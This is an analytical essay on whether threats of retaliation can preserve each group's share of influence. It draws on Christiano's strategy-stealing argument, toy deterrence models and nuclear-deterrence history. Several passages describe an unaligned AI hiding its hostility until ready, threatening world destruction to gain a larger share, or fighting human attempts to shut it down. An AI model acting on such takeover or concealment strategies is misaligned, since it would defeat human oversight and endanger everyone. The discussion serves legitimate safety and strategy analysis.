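# Can the threat of retaliation replace defense in preserving each group's share of influence?

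## What problem is retaliation supposed to solve?

Retaliatory deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards. Nuclear powers have relied on it since the 1950s because none of them can stop a large missile attack once it is launched. It also matters to writers on advanced AI, because some arguments about a future with many AI-equipped groups (states, companies, perhaps AI systems acting for themselves) depend on the assumption that a group can keep a share of influence over later events roughly equal to its starting share of the world's resources. Cheap, destructive weapons that nobody can stop would undermine this assumption. The hope is that fear of punishment would keep anyone from using them.

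### The 99-to-1 argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, controls 1%. The AI seems to have an edge because it knows what it wants and can devote everything to getting it, while humans have yet to work out what they want in the long run. Christiano argues that the humans can split into 99 groups, each holding 1%, and each group can do whatever the AI does, such as investing in computers and land. A hundred equal parties following equally good plans should end up equal, which leaves the humans with about 99%.

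In the meantime, the human groups gather flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose holder can decide later what to use them for. A group's share of influence is its fraction of the total. The strategy-stealing assumption is that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has an analogue that an equally large group of humans could use to gain similar flexible influence. Christiano has in mind humans with aligned AI systems of their own, which find good plans by the same means as the unaligned AI, so nobody has to spy on it or imitate its moves one by one. For most ways of getting rich, the analogue is easy to picture because the plan stays the same except for who receives the money.

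Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail, starting with the possibility that people never learn to build aligned AI. Some readers went through the same list and decided the assumption is mostly false.

The formal support is a theorem by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, about what she calls symmetric unit-sum games. Each of *n* players picks an action without seeing the others' choices. Each player then receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance.

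Taylor proved that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, provided it knows how the opposition chooses its actions. Christiano's case is *k* = 100. In the proof, the coalition divides into *k* − 1 blocs, each as large as the opposition, and every bloc chooses its actions by the opposition's method. Because the rules are the same for every player, each bloc expects the same share as the opposition. The opposition is therefore one of at least *k* equal parties and can expect at most 1/*k* of the shares.

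The result has three limits. It concerns averages, so an expected share of 99% is compatible with a 1% chance of losing everything. The share a coalition can secure also changes in jumps. A coalition with two thirds of the players can secure two thirds of the shares, but in some games a coalition just short of two thirds can get no more than half. Finally, the best way to gather resources depends on a bloc's circumstances, so the bloc must copy a rival's method for fitting plans to circumstances, which may be hard to infer from the rival's behavior. A believer in strategy-stealing can accept these limits, but weapons are a more serious problem for the argument.

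### Why destruction breaks it

In Taylor's games the shares add up to 1 whatever anyone does. Christiano makes the same assumption informally. He expects the range of achievable futures to depend mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet influence, so present decisions mainly settle whose preferences will count. The one large exception he allows is extinction. Ordinary competition fits this assumption well enough, but a destructive war does not, because one side's loss need not be anyone's gain and both sides can end up with nothing.

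A small game shows how much this matters. Players A and B share a button. Pressing it gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. A goes first and may press, pass or surrender. If A passes, B has the same three options. If B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3 and ruin at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

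If the button reaches B, B will press it, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 that B expects from passing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same moves and A moves first, but B takes everything because A prefers losing to risking ruin. Taylor's rules exclude this result because they allow no move that can ruin everyone.

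Timing is a separate problem. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two cowboys in which the slower one feels safe because he plans to copy whatever the faster one does, and is killed before he can draw. The commenter added that equal speed would not help, because the cowboy who waits to copy would not learn that shooting first wins until the other had already shot.

Another reader objected that the assumption does not require copying a strategy after the fact, only that an equally good one was available, and the second cowboy could also have drawn first. That is correct. If there are a hundred equally quick groups, 99 of them human, and whoever strikes first wipes out all the others, a human group will be the survivor 99 times in 100. But every human group would have to be ready to exterminate the rest, and each would get only a chance of surviving, whereas the argument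 was supposed to show that it could keep its share of influence. The humans could instead strike only the AI, and strike early. To do that, they would have to know that it exists and is hostile, and an AI with 1% of the world's resources has every reason to hide until it is ready.

### Cheap destruction

The severity of the problem depends on the cost of weapons and the cost of stopping them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, informally describe the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Scholars usually express it as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat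 a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favors the defender.

An offense-dominant weapon reverses this, because destroying resources with it costs far less than defending them. If the ratio were 1:100, a group with 1% of the world's resources could overwhelm defenses on which everyone else had spent all they owned. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote about conquest, but such a weapon need not capture anything. An engineered plague takes no territory, and its user's share of influence rises because the other groups are gone.

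*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favors the attacker. Its two main examples are engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. An engineered pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. Someone attacking a power grid or a water system needs only one overlooked flaw, so the defender has to find them all. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War program on which the United States spent heavily without getting a shield that could stop a full Soviet missile attack.

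These are reasons rather than measurements, and other authors are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, and treats how to steer the balance as an open question. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that which side has the advantage can depend on how much both sides invest. In their models of ground invasions and of the hunt for unknown software flaws, more investment by both sides first helps the attacker, who exploits gaps in the defender's coverage, and later helps the defender, once those gaps are covered. AI that finds flaws in bulk could therefore eventually make software safer. They doubt that missile defense works this way. So offense dominance looks like a property of particular weapons rather than of all conflict between AI-equipped groups, though one such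 weapon is enough to threaten everyone's share.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also distinguish the cost ratio from first-strike advantage, the gain from moving first. This distinction is the important one for retaliation, because a cost ratio that favors attack does not by itself prevent a reply. If 1% of the world's resources is enough for a devastating attack, it is also enough for a devastating reply. The cowboy could not retaliate because the first attack killed him.

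### Deterrence in place of defense

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of how threatening retaliation differs from defense. As Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, whereas defense reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Defense is physical, so a wall or a vaccine limits the damage whether or not the attacker considered it. Deterrence protects people only if it persuades the attacker not to attack.

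According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder's book on the subject argues that the same weapons once served both to discourage an attack and to beat it back if it came, until the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons separated the two jobs. An army at the border does both, while a missile in a silo can flatten the attacker's cities but can't stop an attack on one's own.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will fail, so it requires a working defense. Deterrence by punishment, or retaliatory deterrence, means threatening to harm the attacker in response, even if the attack succeeds. Denial is almost by definition impossible against an offense-dominant weapon, which leaves only punishment.

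American planners arrived at this position in the 1960s. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which covered nuclear forces for fiscal years 1968 to 1972, Robert McNamara weighed three options. The United States could maintain only the ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack, which he called Assured Destruction. It could add some protection against smaller or more likely attacks. Or it could try to keep American deaths very low even in the heaviest attack the Soviets could launch, whatever they built in response. McNamara rejected the third option as certain to be very expensive and probably infeasible. He estimated that under the approved program, a combined Soviet attack on military and urban targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45% of Americans. He accepted that exposure and counted on the Soviets not to attack.

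A threat to retaliate works only if enough force survives an attack to carry it out. A strategist interviewed by the American broadcaster WGBH recalled that in early writing on nuclear war, Country A bombed Country B's cities at nine o'clock and B bombed A's cities three hours later, as if B's bombers would still be untouched. The new idea was that a surprise attack could target the bombers. If such an attack can destroy the retaliatory force, that force gives an enemy a reason to launch the attack it was meant to prevent.

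Strategists call the ability to retaliate with great damage after absorbing the enemy's best first attack second-strike capability. A disarming strike is a first attack meant to destroy or disable the victim's means of retaliation. According to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, most of its missile submarines were hidden at sea, and 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. If the Soviets had destroyed four fifths of the alert weapons, about 440 would have remained.

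When two sides each have a second-strike capability against the other, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither can protect itself, so whichever side attacks invites its own ruin. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that MAD has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s, and warns that a large lead in AI could end this restraint by making a disarming strike possible.

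A similar standoff among AI-equipped groups might rescue the 99-to-1 argument. If it held, nobody would use the offense-dominant weapons, the total would stay intact, and the groups could go back to competing in ways that others can copy. McNamara insisted that the ability to retaliate must be both actual and credible. Enough of the retaliatory force must survive the attack, and the attacker must believe beforehand that the victim would use it, even though retaliating would not restore anything the victim had lost. Yamashita notes that a government is generally less likely to respond with punishment than with denial, since it may well hesitate to inflict destruction on that scale when the other side can do the same.

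A third condition, which McNamara could largely assume, is that the threat can deter the adversary. He described deterrence as the certainty of suicide for the aggressor's whole society. The Soviet leaders had a society they wanted to keep, but an unaligned AI might not. Christiano's list of failures includes an AI that does not need the living planet humans depend on, one that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share, and one that cares little whether the world survives.

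## When does a threat to retaliate keep shares intact?

An attacker facing a threat of punishment weighs a possible loss against a possible gain, so the threat's strength depends on what the attacker values as well as on what the victim can do. A toy model with arbitrary numbers makes this comparison exact and illustrates which quantities matter and how much.

### Two equal groups

Groups A and B each hold 50 units of resources. A unit stands for anything that gives its holder influence, such as people, factories or computers. Each group has a weapon that destroys 90% of the other's units, and neither can block it. If A attacks, B falls to 5 units. With probability *q*, B's retaliatory force survives and B uses it, which reduces A to 5 units too. The relevant value of *q* is A's estimate, because A decides whether to attack.

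| Outcome | A's units | B's units | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Unanswered attack | 50 | 5 | 55 | 91% |
| Answered attack | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

If B doesn't retaliate after A attacks, A's share rises to 91% because it still has its 50 units and only 55 remain in total. If B retaliates, A's share returns to 50%, but only 10 of the original 100 units are left.

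Carrying out the retaliation therefore restores only the ratio between the groups. B does not get back the 45 units it lost, and another 45 are destroyed. The threat saves resources only if B never has to carry it out. The losses are easy to miss when looking only at shares, because each group has half whether the total is 100 units or 10. If the units are people, a fall from 100 to 10 means nine in ten have died.

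### How large a prize can the threat outweigh?

A's temptation comes from unclaimed resources, which nobody holds yet and which the groups will divide according to their later shares of influence. In Christiano's argument these are mostly distant stars. Call their value *V*, and suppose A values its surviving units plus *V* times its final share. Its two options are then worth:

Waiting: 50 + *V*/2

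Attacking: (1 − *q*)(50 + 10*V*/11) + *q*(5 + *V*/2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain from attacking, which is (9/22)*V*(1 − *q*) − 45*q*. The fraction 9/22, about 41 percentage points, is the rise in A's share after an unanswered attack. The 45 is the number of units A loses if B replies. The threat deters A as long as the net gain is zero or less, which means

*V* ≤ 110*q*/(1 − *q*).

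If A thinks retaliation is 50% likely, the threat outweighs a prize of up to 110, slightly more than everything the two groups own. The limit rises to 990 at *q* = 0.9 and to 10,890 at *q* = 0.99. For the threat to outweigh a prize of *V*, A must believe the probability of retaliation is at least *V*/(*V* + 110). That is 98.9% for a prize of 10,000. For a prize of a million, A must believe its chance of escaping retaliation is no more than about 1 in 9,000.

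Whether *V* is that large depends on how much A values additional stars, as well as on how many stars are available. The formula assumes that A's satisfaction is proportional to its share, so nine tenths of the stars are worth almost twice as much as half of them. Few people value wealth this way. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), a study of deterrence between civilizations, argues that a truly starfaring civilization would have ample space for thousands of years and no need to antagonize newcomers for resources. An actor that finds half the stars nearly as good as all of them behaves as if *V* were small, so a moderate threat is enough to restrain it.

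Making both sides' weapons more destructive changes the limit little. If each attack destroyed only half of its target, the limit would be 150*q*/(1 − *q*), which is somewhat higher than with 90% destruction. A more destructive weapon makes retaliation more damaging, but it also wins the attacker a larger share if no retaliation comes. Bigger arsenals help in this model mainly if they raise *q*.

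*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000) reports that many classical theorists thought equal power and the enormous cost of nuclear war together make deliberate war virtually impossible. Zagare and Kilgour reject this, and note that Norman Angell made the same argument about the cost of war shortly before the First World War. In the result above, A still attacks if the prize is large enough for the *q* it expects, even though A and B are equal in power and a war would ruin both.

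### An attacker that counts only shares

Now let A be a share-maximizer, an actor that cares only about its fraction of total influence and not about how much is destroyed. Waiting gives it 50%. Attacking gives it 91% if no reply comes and 50% if one does. A therefore attacks at any *q* below 1 and is indifferent at *q* = 1. Caution doesn't change this, because attacking never leaves A with a smaller share than waiting.

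This depends on B's reply being equal to A's attack. If the reply instead destroyed 99% of A's units, A would have half a unit against B's 5, a share of 9%. The threat would then deter even a share-maximizer once *q* reached one half. But B would have to hit harder than A did, using only the forces that survived A's attack.

### A bystander changes the result

Suppose a third group, C, also holds 50 units and stays out of the fight. A starts with a third of the total. If A attacks B and B doesn't retaliate, A ends up with 50 of 105 units, or 48%. If B does retaliate, A is left with 5 of 60 units, so its share falls from 33% to 8%, while C's rises to 83%.

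Mutual destruction no longer returns A, a share-maximizer, to its original share. A gains a seventh of the total if its target does not retaliate and loses a quarter if the target does. The threat therefore deters A when *q*/4 is at least (1 − *q*)/7, where *q* is the probability of retaliation. This requires *q* to be at least 4/11, or about 36%. A prize proportional to A's share does not change this threshold, because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

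Even a small bystander lowers the *q* needed to deter a share-maximizer. The threshold would be 61% if C held only 10 units and 91% if it held one. It falls quickly as the number of groups grows, to about 10% among ten equal groups and about 1% among a hundred, since crippling one of 99 rivals barely raises anyone's share.

All of this assumes that A attacks only one group. An engineered plague that spreads everywhere, with its maker immune, would hit B and C together. If neither retaliates, A's share rises to 83%. If one does, all three groups are left with 5 units each and A is back at a third, so the share-maximizer again loses no share by attacking. B and C can still deter it if they reply independently and the second reply destroys 90% of what the first one left, but each must then be at least 57% likely to respond. Bystanders offer much better protection against weapons that an attacker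 has to aim.

Political scientists have debated a similar effect in the study of cooperation. Snidal (2014), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, first printed in 1991, found that the wish to do better than others obstructs cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. Joseph Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' case instead of confronting it. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that such analyses depend on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

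In the toy model, whether the threat of retaliation deters A depends on whom A compares itself with. If A cares about its share of everything, a war with B would lower that share because C survives. If A cares only about its standing against B, C makes no difference, because an attack that B answers leaves the two level again. Bystanders can also matter because, as Korhonen points out, an attempt to exterminate a rival risks leaving survivors or witnesses, who would then become a threat to the attacker.

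### Thresholds in published models

Several published models make the same comparison of gain and loss. In Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, an adversary attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below

gain / (gain + cost),

where the gain is the benefit of an unanswered attack and the cost is the loss if retaliation comes. Putting in A's gain of 9*V*/22 and its cost of 45 gives *V*/(*V* + 110), so the two-group model is a special case of Aambø's rule.

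Aambø uses the rule to study coalitions that own weapons jointly and vote on whether to retaliate. In these coalitions, lowering the number of votes needed to launch raises *q* but also makes mistaken retaliation more likely. Suppose each of four members votes for retaliation with probability 90% after a real attack and 5% when there has been no attack. If three votes are enough to launch, the coalition retaliates after 95% of real attacks, and the chance of a launch without an attack is 0.05%. If two votes are enough, the figures are 99.6% and 1.4%. The three-vote rule would deter A from pursuing a prize of 1,000. Deterring A from pursuing a prize of 10,000 would require the two-vote rule, which makes mistaken retaliation about 29 times as likely. These figures use Aambø's assumption that members vote independently, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely in a real coalition.

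Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, arrives at similar algebra from a different situation. Two states with second-strike capabilities are in a crisis. Neither can credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose, but either can refuse to back down while the risk grows that events will run out of control. Say that prevailing is worth *w*, backing down costs *s* and disaster costs *d*. Holding on at a risk *r* is then worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and backing down is worth −*s*. The largest risk a state will run in order to prevail is therefore

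(*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

If backing down carries no penalty, this formula is the same as Aambø's. A penalty makes the state tolerate more risk. With *w* = 10 and *d* = 90, raising *s* from 0 to 10 doubles the tolerable risk from 10% to 20%. States in Powell's model usually run much less risk than they would tolerate, because holding on longer does not guarantee that the other side will give way. In one of his examples, a state that would accept a 10% risk in return for certain victory runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

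In the two-group model, A keeps its 50% for as long as it waits, so the model has no counterpart to Powell's *s*. Suppose instead that B is growing, and that unless A attacks now, it expects its share to fall to 40% by the time the unclaimed resources are divided. At *q* = 0.9, the largest prize that the threat can outweigh then drops from 990 to about 287. A share-maximizer would attack even if it were certain of retaliation, since mutual ruin would at least hold its share at 50%. This is the logic of preventive war. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a study group under the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace.

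Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a threshold for a nuclear first strike in order to contrast it with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. In the nuclear case, a first strike costs *I* to mount and disarms the enemy with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers ruin worth *D*. Striking pays only if the prize exceeds

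(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

When *I* is zero and π is 1 − *q*, the threshold becomes *Dq*/(1 − *q*), the same form as the limit of 110*q*/(1 − *q*) in the two-group model. The threshold rises with *D*, so the prospect of a worse war deters better.

In Tan's AGI race, ruin comes from an AGI that its makers fail to align, and it hurts the player who waited as much as the player who deployed. The cost of ruin therefore cancels out of the comparison. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys as soon as the prize exceeds *I*/π. With *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and *D* = 1,000, a nuclear first strike requires a prize above 1,020, while deploying AGI requires only a prize above 20. For prizes between 20 and 1,020, each player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if the rival goes first.

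Tan gets this result by assuming that a rival will certainly deploy if the player does not. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The comparison shows that the nuclear formula assumes the player who waits is safe, which is why retaliation deters a first strike.

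### Fear of being struck first

A can wait safely in the toy model only because B never attacks unprovoked. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, analyzed the more realistic case where an enemy might do so. He compared the values each side places on peace, striking first and being struck first. A side's "critical risk", as he called it, is the chance of an enemy attack at which the side is indifferent between waiting and striking. It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first.

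The critical risk can be low in the two-group model. Let *V* be 100, and let either side answer an attack with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5, peace is worth 100 to A, striking first about 98 and being struck first about 35. The threat deters A if A expects no attack, but the critical risk is only 2/65, so A will strike if it thinks there is a chance of just over 3% that B is about to attack. At *q* = 0.9, striking first is worth about 64 and being struck first about 51, and the critical risk rises to 74%. A higher retaliation probability therefore allows the threat to outweigh a larger prize, and it also deters each side even when that side is quite suspicious of the other.

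This led Ellsberg to judge weapons by more than the damage they could do in retaliation. He considered a proposal to base American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add a little to the punishment for a Soviet attack, but a surprise attack could destroy most of them. They would be far more useful in an American first strike, so the Soviets would have more reason to fear one and would be more willing to strike first. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles would have the opposite effect.

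Powell (1989) made the same worry precise in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*. If there is an advantage in going first and war seems likely enough, striking may look like the least bad option even when terrible retaliation is certain to follow. But he also identified four conditions under which a crisis remains completely stable despite that advantage. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a chapter from his 1990 book that later went online, extends the analysis to more than two nuclear superpowers. With *M* superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if none would strike first unless the probability of war seemed higher than (*M* − 1)/*M*. This threshold is two thirds for three powers and 99% for a hundred.

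The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so war need not follow if it fails. It is in tension with the bystander result, though, because extra groups make an attack on one rival less rewarding but also give each group more possible first strikes to fear.

Recent work on AI makes similar points about expectations. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans can trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. The game can have one peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack, and each side's expectations of the other help determine which one occurs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

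### Seizure and smaller attacks

The weapons in the toy model can only destroy. Suppose instead that A captures 45 of B's units intact. An unanswered attack then leaves A with 95 units, or 95% of the total. If B replies and destroys 90% of A's holdings, A keeps 9.5 units to B's 5, a share of 66%, so a share-maximizer would attack even if it were certain of a reply. For an attacker who also values surviving units, the largest prize that the threat can outweigh at *q* = 0.9 falls from 990 to about 173. At *q* = 0.5, A attacks even if there are no unclaimed resources, because the captured units are worth more than the risk of a reply. The model therefore overstates how well retaliation works when an attacker can take things intact, unless the reply is aimed at what the attacker took.

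Attacks can also be much smaller than the ones in the model. A group could take two or three units at a time, expecting its victim not to retaliate with a weapon that would ruin both. Safety from the largest attacks may even encourage these smaller attacks. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which conventional war is much less likely when either side has a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. That incentive depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects of the other. Removing it therefore protects the total from nuclear destruction but leaves a group less protected against losing its share piece by piece in conventional wars.

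### When the threat fails

Defense and deterrence differ most clearly once an attack has begun. Suppose B has a shield that stops half the damage, so that an attack destroys 45% of its 50 units instead of 90%. If A attacks, B keeps 27.5 units. With a retaliatory force and no shield, B keeps 5 units, whether or not it retaliates.

B's shield also strengthens the threat. An unanswered attack lifts A's share only to 65%, while an answered one cuts it to 15%, so even a share-maximizer holds back once *q* reaches 30%. This works only if A has no shield. If both sides have one, an answered attack returns A to 50%, and the share-maximizer is again willing to attack. If only A has one, an answered attack leaves A with 85%. Where weapons are offense-dominant, even half a shield may cost more than B can afford.

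In *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (1967), the economist Martin McGuire similarly describes a state dividing its budget between offense and defense as buying a set of possible war outcomes. When both sides raise their budgets, the set loses mostly mild outcomes, whereas better defensive technology removes mostly the worst ones. McGuire expected missile defenses to become effective and affordable in the 1970s and thought they might partly replace deterrence. The later Strategic Defense Initiative did not fulfil that hope.

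Retaliation can save something after an attack if the attacker still has weapons to fire. The toy model leaves out this possibility because it ends after one exchange. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, describes an American strategy based on it. If the Soviets struck American missiles and bombers first, the United States would retaliate against their unused weapons to weaken any later attack on its cities. The plan depended on Soviet restraint, because a massive opening attack on the cities would leave little to save. In public, the Soviet government insisted that it would hit cities whether it struck first or second.

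## Has nuclear deterrence preserved states' resources and their influence?

Nuclear-armed states have lived under threats of retaliation since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons. Their history is the longest test of such threats. These threats may prevent a state's destruction without preserving its share of influence, since a country can lose territory, allies and economic weight even if nobody fires a nuclear weapon.

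### Eight decades without a nuclear attack

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Supporters of deterrence consider this their best evidence. Zagare and Kilgour, critics of the classical theory, reply that if the Cold War was as dangerous as some people now think, its stability still needs an explanation.

The period included some narrow escapes. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) recounts that American forces went to the alert level just below the one for imminent nuclear war, while President Kennedy's top military advisers urged an invasion. The Soviets probably already had short-range nuclear weapons on the island to use against an invading force. Kennedy had also publicly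 threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union if any missile was launched from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere. Fear of war helped both leaders resolve the crisis but had not prevented it, and an invasion could have led to a nuclear exchange that neither wanted.

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The alarm was indeed false because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

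Steward counts three crises in which nuclear war was a serious prospect: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors, and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been 73%. Even at 50% each, it would have been 12.5%.

Counting the years without a nuclear war doesn't help much either. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the world would get through 80 years without one about 45% of the time. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the figure would be 99%. Eight decades without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Yet over the next century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 63% at the higher risk and 1% at the lower.

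It is also unclear how much of the peace is due to the threat of retaliation. Steward points out that most nuclear powers are rich countries that have a lot to lose in any large war and are tied together by trade. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, says in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* that the statistical evidence that the peace will last is not very strong. Some of the conditions behind the peace have already changed. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026.

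### Counting wars between nuclear states

Political scientists have tried to make up for the shortage of crises by comparing pairs of states year by year. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. He estimated that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Steward gives the 95% confidence range as 893,000 to 8.5 million.

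These figures are not believable because the data contained no war between two nuclear states, and ordinary regression methods break down when an event never happens in one of the groups. The model's fit keeps improving as the estimated chance of war approaches zero, so there is no finite estimate of the effect. Bell and Miller (2013) replicated the work and reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Correcting for an exaggeration that large leaves little or nothing of the original effect.

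*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), the full reanalysis, used a method that copes better with rare events. It found that pairs of nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less belligerent in smaller disputes. The estimate for war depends heavily on whether Kargil counts as one, and a difference of about 100 battlefield deaths decides that. Steward reports that non-nuclear pairs are 1.6 times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs if Kargil is left out, but about half as likely if it is counted. The 95% range for this ratio is 0.09 to 30 without Kargil and 0.08 to 3 with it, so nuclear weapons might greatly reduce the chance of war, or they might increase it.

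More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) compares 44 nuclear pairs of states between 1954 and 2010 with 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons. Of the nuclear pairs, 25 had no military conflict. But many of the non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had nothing to fight about, so we can learn little from them about what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb.

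*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzes Bell and Miller's evidence, taking these differences between pairs into account. It finds no robust tendency for nuclear weapons to make their owners more aggressive, but it does find a robust deterrent effect, since nuclear states are less often the targets of aggression. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), which studied international crises from 1945 to 2000, similarly found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. The evidence that nuclear weapons give some protection against conventional attack is thus better than the evidence about nuclear war, which has never happened between two nuclear powers.

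### Fighting below the nuclear threshold

The stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, is the idea that safety from nuclear war encourages smaller wars. A stable nuclear balance makes escalation unlikely, so a border war is less risky. The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that the paradox would make small wars more common, because an attacker could never be sure that events would stay under control.

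In a 2015 model that Bailo and Goldsmith summarize, Robert Powell attributes small wars to a risk of nuclear war high enough to frighten the stronger side, whereas Snyder attributed them to nuclear war being unlikely. In Powell's model, a challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances if the war stays limited, but also makes escalation to nuclear war more likely. This risk restrains a strong state with little at stake and helps a weaker one that cares more about the outcome. According to Powell, this is why India does not dare use its larger army to the full against Pakistan, which can therefore make small attacks that the prospect of a large Indian response would otherwise deter.

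Rauchhaus found support for the paradox, but Bell and Miller did not. Bailo and Goldsmith examined three rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They compared each rivalry, after both rivals had the bomb, with a weighted combination of other pairs of states whose record of conflict had been similar before then. Only India and Pakistan fought more than the comparison predicted. The North Korean result is less certain because the data covered only a few years after the country's first nuclear test in 2006.

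Nuclear rivals can also fight through others. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. A state can lose allies and clients in such wars even if its own territory and arsenal are untouched.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, to recover land Israel had occupied in 1967. Israel reportedly armed eight aircraft with nuclear weapons during the war but did not use them. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, another nuclear power, and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. Wilson uses the two wars to cast doubt on nuclear deterrence (*Ward Wilson Wednesdays Part 3*, 2013).

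The two attacks do show that possessing nuclear weapons doesn't prevent every attack. But neither attacker was trying to wipe out a nuclear state, and the leaders had reason to think that a limited attack would not bring a nuclear reply. In *Tempting Fate*, Paul Avey studied decisions by states without nuclear weapons to confront states that have them. According to a *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, Avey argues that these leaders can judge how likely nuclear use is by examining the opponent's costs and benefits. In the two-group model's terms, the probability of retaliation depends on the type of attack as well as the arsenal. It can be high for an invasion of the homeland and close to zero for the capture of some islands.

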